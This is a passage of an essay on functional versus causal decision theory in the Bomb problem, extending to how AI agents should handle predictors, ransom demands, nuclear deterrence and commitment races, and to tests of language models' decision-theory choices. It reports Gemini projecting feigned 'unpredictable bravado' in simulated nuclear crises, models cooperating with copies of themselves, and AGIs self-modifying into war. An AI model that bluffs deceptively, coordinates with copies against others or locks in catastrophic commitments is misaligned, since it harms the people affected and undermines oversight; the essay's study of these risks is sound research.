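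Heighn objects that FDT and CDT agents face different problems here. Because the father followed FDT, his choice depends on the same procedure as an FDT agent's choice but not on a CDT agent's. The objection is fair, because two people who would make the same choice can have different prospects just because they hold different theories. Heighn proposes a revised case in which the father followed whatever decision procedure the agent follows. In that case, FDT agents have children and live miserably, while CDT agents almost certainly never exist.

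The revision answers Schwarz's claim that CDT agents do better, but a version of the guaranteed-payoffs objection remains. One commenter protested, "you already exist!" Heighn replied that if you exist and always decide as your father did, then you will have children.

That reply works if your choice and your father's can never differ, but Heighn's own figures put the match at 99%, so they sometimes do. If you exist and decide not to have children, yours is one of the cases where the choices differ, and you get the life worth $1,000,000 instead of the one worth $100,000. Under FDT, you should still have children, although you already exist and know that they will make you miserable.

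## Deciding what to judge: the act, the disposition or the commitment

Critics and defenders of FDT agree that, before the predictor makes her forecast, it is better to be someone who would accept the loss. They disagree about whether accepting it is rational at the time of the choice. But they may be judging different things, the critics an act and the defenders the kind of agent who would perform it.

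### Standards and procedures

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill borrows a distinction from moral philosophy. A criterion of rightness is a standard that makes acts right or wrong, while a decision procedure is a way of working out what to do. For example, a utilitarian judges acts by their effects, but may do more good by almost never lying than by calculating the effects of each lie.

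A theory can also judge acts indirectly. Some rule-consequentialists ask which set of rules would have the best consequences, and call an act right if it conforms to those rules, even if another act would have had better consequences. MacAskill couldn't tell from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper whether FDT judges acts, agents or procedures. He concluded that they mostly ask which procedure would bring an agent the most utility over her lifetime, and then judge each act by whether it fits that procedure.

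If so, he argues, FDT isn't a rival to CDT and EDT, which are standards for acts. It would also be a poor decision procedure for human beings. Nobody could do the calculations for any of the three theories at every moment, so the best procedure for us is a collection of rough heuristics.

A defender can reject this classification. An FDT agent who takes Left has done the whole calculation, so she isn't using a rule of thumb to save effort. FDT is better understood as an indirect standard, on which an act is right if it is the best output for the agent's decision procedure. But the defender then has to explain why the best output should be the right act for someone who can see that it will kill her.

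### Global CDT

MacAskill prefers to keep CDT and apply it to everything. Under his "global CDT", the right act, the right character and the right set of rules are each the one with the highest expected utility. These verdicts can conflict. In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the one facing Schwarz's two clones, betrayal can be the right act even though the right character is a cooperative one, for instance because others can tell what you are like.

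MacAskill doesn't apply this view to Bomb, but it is easy to apply. Before the simulation, the disposition to take Left is the right one to acquire, because acquiring it would cause the predictor to leave the box empty. Once there is a bomb in the box, taking Left is still the wrong act, even if it comes from that disposition.

However, the verdict on the disposition depends on when the predictor ran her simulation. MacAskill says only that she died long ago, so she may have run it before you were born, using facts about the world that would produce you. In that case, your character didn't cause her prediction or affect what is in the box, and global CDT would favour being a Right-taker, because a Right-taker avoids the bomb if there is one. Even if she ran the simulation after you were born, the best disposition to have once you have seen the bomb is a Right-taker's. Being a Left-taker is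 better only while it can still influence her prediction.

### Parfit and Gauthier on dispositions

Parfit imagines a similar case in *Reasons and Persons*, in which he shares a desert island with a man who owns a bomb and always carries out his threats. The man makes Parfit work as his slave by threatening to blow up the island. Parfit could free himself by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats, because the man would then gain nothing by making them. It would be rational to make this change despite the small risk that the man threatens him anyway. One day the man forgets that Parfit has changed and repeats his threat to get a coconut. Parfit refuses, knowing what will happen, and the bomb kills them both.

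Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it at the end, and he calls this "rational irrationality". As in Bomb, the disposition nearly always protects the person who has it, who dies over something trivial only when someone makes a rare mistake. Parfit would presumably have called taking Left irrational too.

MacAskill avoids the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that the same thing is both rational and irrational. He would say that the act is irrational but the disposition behind it is rational. Parfit reaches the same verdict about the island, so they differ mostly in wording.

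Gauthier originally took the opposite view, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He held that a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect at least as much utility from her choices as she would get with any other disposition, and that acting on a rational disposition is rational. The disposition to take Left passes this test when judged before the prediction, so his principle implies that taking Left is rational. Schwarz pointed out in his referee's report that FDT closely resembles both Gauthier's proposal and Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory", and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares mentioned neither.

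Gauthier had also argued that it could be rational to carry out a nuclear threat after it had failed to deter an attack. He later abandoned this view and adopted the stricter test for keeping commitments, under which you take Right when you see the bomb. His change of mind counts against the defenders, because he began on their side and the failed threat resembles Bomb more closely than a promise to a rescuer does.

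### McClennen and Meacham on plans

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice. A resolute agent who has adopted a good plan carries it out, even at a step where she would prefer to do something else if she were choosing afresh. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some of these arguments are based on an assessment of ways of deliberating instead of single acts, and support acting on a beneficial way of deliberating even when this goes against the agent's present preferences.

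Resolute choice seems to imply that an agent who planned before the simulation to take Left should still take Left. But MacAskill doesn't say that his agent ever made a plan, and without one, resolute choice doesn't apply to her.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives a rule that requires no earlier plan. Under his "cohesive decision theory", you do what you would have bound yourself to do if you had been able to. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem you might face, and its value is

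CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, iu(w) is the utility of w by your initial preferences, and ic(w : CS) is your initial credence in w on the supposition that you follow the strategy CS. As in UDT, you rank the strategies without using what you have learned, and then perform the act that the best one assigns to your present problem.

Meacham wrote nine years before Bomb, and the two versions of his theory can give different answers to it. On the evidential version, you should take Left, because if you suppose that you would take Left, the box is almost certainly empty. On the causal version, the answer depends on whether your strategy could have influenced the prediction. Meacham describes a Newcomb problem in which the prediction is made before the agent is born. A causalist would take both boxes there even if she could bind herself to a choice, because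 nothing she did could affect the prediction. If the simulation in Bomb also came before your birth, the causal version recommends Right.

Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what looks reasonable by her initial credences instead of her current ones. He replied that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility in the standard way, the question assumes that his theory is false. If the question is why we should believe the theory, he said we should believe it to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. By that test, Bomb is direct evidence against the evidential version.

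### Theories that recommend their own replacement

Defenders of FDT think it is a mistake to separate the rational act from the best disposition. They point out that a CDT or EDT agent who knew that predictors would study her would want to stop following her theory. Suppose she can buy a pill that would turn her into a Left-taker before the predictor runs the simulation. If burning is as bad as losing $10 million, she should pay up to almost $100 for the pill. If she later saw a bomb, she should pay up to $9,999,900 for an antidote. But if she expected to take the antidote, the pill would be useless, because the predictor would foresee that too. An FDT agent needs neither the pill nor the antidote, because she would take Left anyway.

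Meacham, following Brian Skyrms, calls a decision rule self-recommending if, by the rule's own standard, no strategy is better than the one its followers adopt. He doesn't expect a rule to meet this condition in every case. An agent who will forget how a coin landed may do better by always betting on heads than by following any sensible rule, and that isn't a fault in the rule. He therefore considers only agents who update normally, keep the same preferences and expect to follow the rule. Even for these agents, CDT and EDT are sometimes not self-recommending.

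EDT fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and in a betting case from Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. If an evidentialist hears that she will win, she prefers to win $2, and if she hears that she will lose, she prefers to lose only $1. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox, and can expect to lose $7 over the series. A causalist ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7, as could an evidentialist who was able to commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing the announcements.

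CDT can fail even without a predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve in turn. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but she will lose 10 units if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking any one piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so if she follows CDT she takes them all and ends up with −9 units. She would have done better to commit in advance to stopping after a hundred pieces.

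Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne concluded that cases like Eve's show the value of being able to bind yourself, rather than a fault in standard decision theory. Meacham disagrees. He thinks a bad result in one situation counts against a theory even if the agent would have been fine in a situation where she had more options.

That is a good reply for FDT's defenders, but it also weakens one of their own arguments. When critics object that a Left-taker burns, defenders often answer that Left-takers almost never find a bomb. That answer also excuses a bad result in one situation because the agent does well in others.

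Critics usually answer, as Gibbard and Harper did, that such predictors reward irrationality. Bentham's Bulldog repeats this complaint about FDT. Meacham finds it unsatisfying because it shows only that causalists are consistent. An evidentialist will reply that an act that predictably brings a reward is the rational act. Critics have a better answer in Parfit's island example, because many people who would willingly become threat-ignorers can still see the final refusal as a mistake.

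A CDT agent wouldn't choose to become an FDT agent anyway because, as Soares concedes, a true causalist sticks to CDT in problems that have already begun. She would want a replacement, sometimes called Son-of-CDT, that takes account only of predictions her new character can influence. If she adopted it after the simulation in Bomb had run, she would still take Right. The argument from self-replacement therefore supports FDT's advice about future predictors much better than its advice to MacAskill's agent.

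### Who gets the most utility, and from when?

Yudkowsky and Soares give most weight to the argument that FDT agents get more utility. MacAskill finds several different claims in their statements of it. Sometimes they compare how agents do over their lives, sometimes the average result if an agent faced the same dilemma repeatedly, and sometimes the expected result, without saying when the expectation is calculated. They also describe an FDT agent who accepts low utility in the actual world because her choice does well in worlds where she would have observed something else.

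In Bomb, the average loss depends heavily on whom we count and when we start counting. The table gives this loss, assuming that burning is as bad as losing $10 million and that everyone would take Left if it were empty.

| Whom we count | When we start | Left-takers lose | Right-takers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who faces the predictor | Before her prediction | 10^-17 dollars | Almost $100 |
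| Everyone who sees a bomb | When they see it | $10 million | $100 |
| People we assign to a loaded or an empty box by tossing a coin | Before the toss | $5 million | $50 |

The last row illustrates a test Schwarz proposed in the comments under his essay. A commenter had argued that the situations where FDT agents do worse are less likely than those where they do better. Schwarz granted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but thought it was more relevant to compare theories across a wide range of problems "no matter how these problems came about". He admitted that he couldn't prove this was the right test. His test removes the connection between what people would do and what they face. Left-takers have no other advantage, so the test favours CDT as reliably as the first row favours FDT.

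Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the argument by asking which theory you would want your daughter to follow. They say that if you would be delighted to hear that she follows FDT, it would be strange for another theory to be correct and for you to hide the textbooks from her to keep her from believing it. MacAskill answers that his hopes would depend on what he knew. If a long-dead predictor had filled some opaque boxes and he didn't know what was in them, he would hope that his daughter followed EDT or FDT, but if he knew and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT.

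The same is true in Bomb. A parent who knows only that the daughter will face the predictor should hope that she is a Left-taker, while a parent who can see the bomb should hope that she takes Right. Both want her to do well, and their hopes differ only because the second parent knows about the bomb. The daughter also knows about it when she chooses.

Plain averages don't always favour FDT either. Bentham's Bulldog points out that in the smoking lesion problem, evidentialists who refuse to smoke will on average be healthier than smokers. A defender of FDT will say that this correlation is irrelevant. That seems right, but it means we must decide which correlations count before we can say who gets the most utility, and CDT, EDT and FDT disagree about which ones count.

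### Recasting FDT as commitment theory

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes that FDT's defenders stop presenting their view as a theory of rational choice. Its first example is a blackmail case, in which a near-perfect predictor can threaten to reveal something embarrassing unless you pay $100. Making the threat itself leaves him slightly worse off, so he does it only if he expects you to pay. Everyone agrees that if you can commit yourself beforehand not to pay, you should. The author generalises this into a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to.

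An agent who keeps the great commitment will act almost exactly like an FDT agent, but she doesn't have to believe that she can influence the past or that burning to death is the rational choice. On this view, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about when an agent should make her future self choose irrationally. Her reason to keep the commitment is something like loyalty to her past self.

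The author tests the idea on Bomb*, the version in which Right holds a glitter bomb. An agent who has made the great commitment sees the live bomb and panics. The agent works out that, before the prediction, a tiny risk of burning was better than near-certain hours of cleaning, and curses the predictor for the mistake. The agent lunges for Right but stops inches away, unable to "betray" the past self who made the commitment. An hour later, the agent takes Left.

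This makes it easier to imagine a real person taking Left. People stay loyal to the dead, or to their own earlier promises, even when they suffer terribly for it, and we can understand them without thinking that they gain by it. The author compares the commitment to telling yourself at night to get up early, which can get you out of bed even when you don't feel like it. The author concedes that whether anyone could keep such a commitment in front of a live bomb is an empirical question.

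The story also supports Schwarz's observation elsewhere that an agent who had bound herself to take one box wouldn't decide to do so when the time came, but would "blindly execute the plan". He says this even though he is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves. The agent in the story, who wants to take Right and finds that she can't, seems to be in much the same position. A critic can accept that such an agent would take Left, and even that making the commitment was wise, without accepting that anyone could rationally decide to take Left.

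### What the new name leaves open

The proposal resembles global CDT, since under both a good commitment can lead to an irrational act. The author thinks global CDT does worse in some cases that nobody anticipated. Suppose counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and you learn the losing digit before you first hear of the bet. The digit could never have been different, so once you know it, a disposition to pay has no expected benefit. You still pay under the great commitment, because you ask what you would have committed to before you knew the digit.

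The essay describes the great commitment as good by definition, but a causalist could make a narrower one that excludes any prediction made before she committed herself. She would get the same benefits from later predictors, and she wouldn't have to burn because of an earlier predictor's mistake. The author replies that hardly anyone needs to worry about this, because nobody has yet predicted us in enough detail for it to matter. In Bomb, however, the predictor has predicted the agent in that much detail. A causalist in her position has no reason to want the commitment to cover this prediction unless she committed herself before the simulation ran.

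An agent who has never made any commitment is a harder case for the proposal. Under FDT she should still take Left, but with no commitment to keep, loyalty to her past self gives her no reason to. To reach FDT's answer, the author would have to say, as Meacham does, that she should honour a commitment she would have made, and the critics can again ask why she should.

Commitment theory removes part of the dispute by conceding it. If taking Left is irrational and the agent does it out of loyalty, then FDT fails as a theory of rational choice, which is what MacAskill set out to show. Wei Dai objected for this reason. In a comment under the essay, he said he cared more about winning the argument over what "rational" means than about making FDT's advice more palatable. Until the more elegant view that we should simply do what is rational at all times had been ruled out, he didn't want to concede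 that we should force our future selves to be irrational.

Schmied, who wrote the essay, largely agreed, and recommended the new framing mainly as a way to begin conversations with people who find FDT absurd. He writes in a footnote that it "ultimately fails because no one can actually avoid metaphysics", and that the view of FDT's defenders is much closer to the truth. He told a reader that he prefers an updateless form of EDT that takes alternate realities into account. His sequence *Decision theory and metaphysics* starts from commitment theory and then defends the metaphysical claims that he thinks the full view needs. If those claims are true, the agent in Bomb may have a reason to care about the worlds where the box is empty, and taking Left might be rational.

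## Deciding whether an AI agent should keep a policy that leads to certain catastrophe

Engineers who build an AI agent have to decide how it would act in cases like Bomb, even if philosophers never agree on what is rational there. They can change its code or training, so its dispositions are largely up to them.

Predicting such an agent is also more realistic than predicting a person. Nobody can copy a person and test her in advance, but a language model is a file, and anyone who has it can run the model on a situation before it arises. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that several AI agents may use the same model to make their decisions, so we shouldn't assume that they choose independently.

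A commenter under *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test of chatbots from early 2026, noted that a model gives the same output for the same input if you fix its random numbers. Someone replied that nearly all models run with some randomness, so a predictor can know only how often the model would give each answer.

That randomness matters in Bomb. Suppose a model takes Left 99% of the time on seeing a bomb, and the predictor runs a copy once. The copy takes Right 1% of the time, and in those cases the predictor plants a bomb and the real model nearly always takes Left. If the bomb does $10 million of damage, this policy costs about $99,000 on average, while always taking Right costs $100. For the policy to cost less than $100 on average, the model would have to take Left more than about 99,999 times in 100,000.

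### Whether "what should we build?" is a question for decision theory

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill separates "what should we code into an AI?" from the question of which acts are rational. He expects the answer to the coding question to be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, because it depends on particular facts about the world and on the agent's computing power.

Demski doesn't think the two questions can be separated so cleanly. He suggests evaluating an algorithm's output for one particular input, which avoids the worry about computing power because it doesn't require working out which general procedure a limited mind should run. By that measure, "Left" is the best output in Bomb even under MacAskill's global CDT, provided that changing the algorithm's output also changes what the predictor's copy does. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher quoted in *Reframing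 LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, attributes much of the disagreement to different ideas of what decision theory is for.

MacAskill's answer seems more useful to an engineer. Whether to build an agent that takes Left depends on how accurate the likely predictors are, what they want and how they respond to a refusal, and an engineer can't get these facts from FDT's formula. Defenders of FDT can accept that, since the engineer can still use the formula to work out which facts to look for.

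### The ransomware version

A version of Bomb from July 2026 gives the predictor a motive. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data. The company can then pay to get the data back, which corresponds to taking Right, or refuse and lose it, which corresponds to taking Left with the bomb inside. If the company refuses, the extortionist has wasted his work and attracted police attention and bad publicity, so he predicts the company's response first and attacks only if he expects it to pay.

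With the original $100 payment and an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, the result is the same as in Bomb. An example with more ordinary sums shows where the policy fails. Suppose an AI agent answers ransom demands for a company, and an extortionist has stolen an older version of the agent to practise on. The ransom is $1 million, the data are worth $5 million, and each refusal costs the extortionist $50,000. Half the companies he considers would refuse.

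| | His predictions are right 99% of the time | His predictions are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| His average profit from attacking a company he expects to refuse | −$39,500 | $55,000 |
| Whom he attacks | Only companies he expects to pay | Everyone |
| Average loss for a company that would refuse | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Average loss for a company that would pay | $990,000 | $1 million |

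At 90% accuracy, one in ten of the companies the attacker expects to refuse would actually pay. That chance of $1 million outweighs the $50,000 he loses on each of the others, so he attacks them all, and refusing doesn't deter him. FDT therefore recommends paying at 90% accuracy but refusing at 99%. CDT recommends paying in both cases once he has attacked.

The designer has to know how much a refusal hurts the extortionist, as well as how accurate his predictions are. A designer who considered only accuracy would get the 90% case wrong. Refusing would look better, because if the extortionist spared every company he expected to refuse, a refuser would lose $500,000 on average and a payer $900,000.

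Even at 99% accuracy, he attacks one refuser in a hundred by mistake, and that company loses $5 million when it could have paid $1 million. Describing the case as a game makes such a loss more familiar, because players often accept a bad result on one branch for the sake of the others, but it doesn't show that the company should go through with the refusal. Game theorists have long disagreed about whether a player should honour a commitment that is no longer in the player's interest.

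### Retaliating after deterrence has failed

Nuclear deterrence raises the same problem with much larger losses. An enemy is less likely to attack a government that would retaliate, but if the enemy attacks anyway, retaliating only adds to the deaths.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate even though retaliating would be wrong. He added that a rational and morally good person might be unable to form that intention without first corrupting herself, because she would know she had conclusive reasons not to act on it. Gauthier originally thought that if forming the intention was rational, so was carrying it out, but he later gave up this view.

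Engineers could retrain an AI system to make the same change in it that Kavka's leader would have to make in herself. They would also find it harder to bluff. A human leader can threaten retaliation while privately intending never to carry it out, but an enemy who could run the AI system's code in advance would discover that it wouldn't retaliate.

A policy of retaliation can raise or lower the expected number of deaths. Suppose an attack would kill 10 million people and retaliation would kill another 100 million. If a government that wouldn't retaliate faces a 10% chance of attack, the expected toll is 1 million. A policy of retaliation lowers the toll to 550,000 if it reduces the chance of attack to 0.5%, but raises it to 1.1 million if it reduces the chance only to 1%. A small error in estimating how the enemy will respond can therefore reverse the comparison. Unlike the agent in Bomb,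 who burns only herself, a government that retaliates also kills people who had no part in the decision.

King's College London's *shall we play a game* describes simulated nuclear crises in which three language models each took a different approach. Gemini borrowed from Richard Nixon's "madman" theory, projecting "unpredictable bravado" while, by its own account, calculating coldly. Such an act would fail against an opponent who could read Gemini's reasoning.

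### A small doubt about a very large loss

Suppose the bomb would destroy a trillion dollars' worth of infrastructure. At MacAskill's error rate, the predictor's mistakes cost a Left-taker only a trillionth of a dollar on average. But suppose there is also a one-in-a-billion chance that the agent's model of the situation is wrong and the bomb will be there whatever its policy. That adds

10^-9 × $10^12 = $1,000

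to the expected cost of taking Left, ten times the $100 that the policy saves. FDT itself then recommends Right, as long as the agent's prior includes the doubt. The doubt would have to be below one in ten billion for Left to come out ahead.

A prior that omits or understates the doubt is dangerous because an updateless agent doesn't correct its policy once the evidence arrives. In the earlier example of the extortionist who is right 99% of the time, suppose the company's agent thinks there is a 1% chance that he instead attacks everyone and predicts nothing. By that prior, refusing costs $99,500 on average and paying costs about $990,000, so the agent adopts a policy of refusing.

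When the attack comes, a committed refuser should think it about equally likely that the extortionist misread it and that he never tried to predict it. The agent refuses anyway. If half of all extortionists don't try to predict the agent, refusing costs about $2.5 million on average and paying costs about $1 million. The agent could have planned to pay if it saw other evidence, such as reports of attacks on refusers everywhere, but only if its designers had given it a prior under which those reports would matter.

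### Racing to commit

A policy of refusing deters an extortionist only if it is in place when he makes his prediction, so everyone has a reason to commit early. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes where this can lead. An agent that cares only about the consequences of each choice will give in to credible threats, and will make threats whenever it expects others to give in. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, unless both do so at once. The outcome depends on who learns of the other's commitment before making one, which may differ from the order in which they commit.

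In Kokotajlo's main example, two artificial general intelligences think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

Two reasonable standards can conflict. Suppose two agents have $100 to divide, and the second can't use more than $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained, so the first gets $66.67 and the second $33.33. If each agent insists on the solution that favours it, their demands total $116.67.

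Kokotajlo thinks AI systems could be more prone to such disasters than people, because changing a system's code is an easy way to make a lasting and credible commitment. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, possibly before the agent has thought them through. He once resolved to be updateless himself and is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

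An agent could try to avoid a race to commit first by making sure that the other side gains nothing from doing so. If the other side commits to offering it $1 out of $10, the agent can accept with a probability just below 5/9, so that the other side expects slightly less than the $5 it would get from an even split. This works only if the two sides roughly agree on what a fair split is, and the agents in Kokotajlo's example don't.

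Researchers have tried other ways to limit premature commitments. In 2023, Macé, Clifton and Kollin tried to make an updateless agent respond partly to new information, though *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* expresses doubt that their method works. Agents could also agree to require a delay before any commitment becomes binding, and to withdraw commitments that turn out to clash, although the delay might set off races of its own. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain or fight that leave none of them worse off. Nobody seems to have proposed a rule in 2025 or 2026 for when an AI agent should abandon its policy in a case like Bomb.

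### Making an exception for certain catastrophe

The obvious rule is to keep the policy unless keeping it would certainly cause a catastrophe. In Bomb, this exception defeats the policy of taking Left. An agent that follows the rule takes Right whenever the bomb is in Left, so it nearly always pays the $100, which seems a small price for never burning.

Making an exception to the policy to avoid certain catastrophe loses little in Bomb, partly because MacAskill's agent will never meet another predictor. But a widely used AI system might meet thousands. If an extortionist knows that the system pays whenever refusal would be catastrophic, he will threaten a catastrophe, and he can demand payment again later. The exception therefore encourages worse threats.

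If the loss is again a trillion dollars and a single one-in-a-billion doubt covers all the agent's encounters, the exception is worth $1,000 in expectation. Ten $100 payments would cancel that out, as would a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody uses the exception to extract $1 million.

Keeping the exception secret doesn't help against someone who can run the code. If the agent hands the decision to a human, the extortionist only has to predict the human, who will probably pay. Applying the exception at random helps very little. In the ransomware example, an extortionist who knew how often the agent paid would attack if it paid more than about 4.8% of the time, so to deter the attack the agent would have to accept the loss more than 95% of the time.

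Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, defends a stricter approach than this exception, which is to train AI systems with absolute constraints that forbid certain acts however much value they would produce. Barrington thinks an AI system that attempts mass murder is more likely to be severely misaligned, meaning that it has goals its designers didn't intend, than to have calculated correctly that mass murder maximises expected value. A similar argument applies to an agent that reasons its way to a trillion-dollar loss to honour a policy. Its reasoning probably contains a mistake, and an absolute constraint would prevent the loss even if nobody found the mistake.

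For losses on this scale, the exception seems worth making. Nobody knows whether the chance of a mistaken model is one in a billion or one in a million, and at one in a million the exception would be worth $1 million. Designers can also use other means to limit what an extortionist gains from the exception. For example, a company with good backups has much less need for a policy on ransom demands.

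### How current language models answer

Nobody seems to have published a test of current language models on Bomb. The available tests mostly use Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy or a similar agent. EDT and FDT usually agree about those cases but disagree about Bomb, so a model that takes one box or cooperates with its copy might still take Right when it sees a bomb.

The most thorough test of how AI models reason about decision theory is DTBench, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, it has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, and the other 130 test which theory a model favours. Random guessing would score 40% on the 407. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the 407 correctly. A leading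 model can therefore reason accurately about predictors and copies, but this score doesn't show how it would choose.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked which theory is correct. It also shows that training can shift such preferences. Kimi K2.6 faced a set of 32 prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. If both players cooperated, each earned 1 point, and if both defected, neither earned anything. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

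If a fraction c of the sampled answers cooperate, a cooperating answer earns 2c − 1 points on average and a defecting answer earns 2c. So defecting always scores better within a group, although a group of cooperators does better than a group of defectors. The training reinforced answers that beat their group's average, so Kimi learned to defect. It also became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's questions about attitudes, 24 of its answers switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 switched the other way. The experimenters stress that their set-up was very simplified, but the results suggest that engineers can't assume a model will keep its views on decision theory through later training.

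Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma, telling each one how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and collecting ten answers at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in seven answers out of ten, and stopped cooperating above that. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. An agent that responds to such scores could easily come to believe that a predictor had modelled it when none had.

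In the informal test from early 2026, the author asked seven models for their personal answer to Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. The author then reduced the million-dollar prize to $1,001. Only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes, which the author read as a sign that they hadn't been reasoning from principle.

But with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth $990.99 and taking both is worth $1,010.01, so FDT recommends switching too. One box is the better choice only if her accuracy is above about 99.95%. Grok 4 calculated roughly the right figures but still took one box, and Claude Opus 4.5 also took one box because the problem's "logical structure is identical". In a case like Bomb, the mistake of keeping a policy that the calculations no longer support could be fatal.
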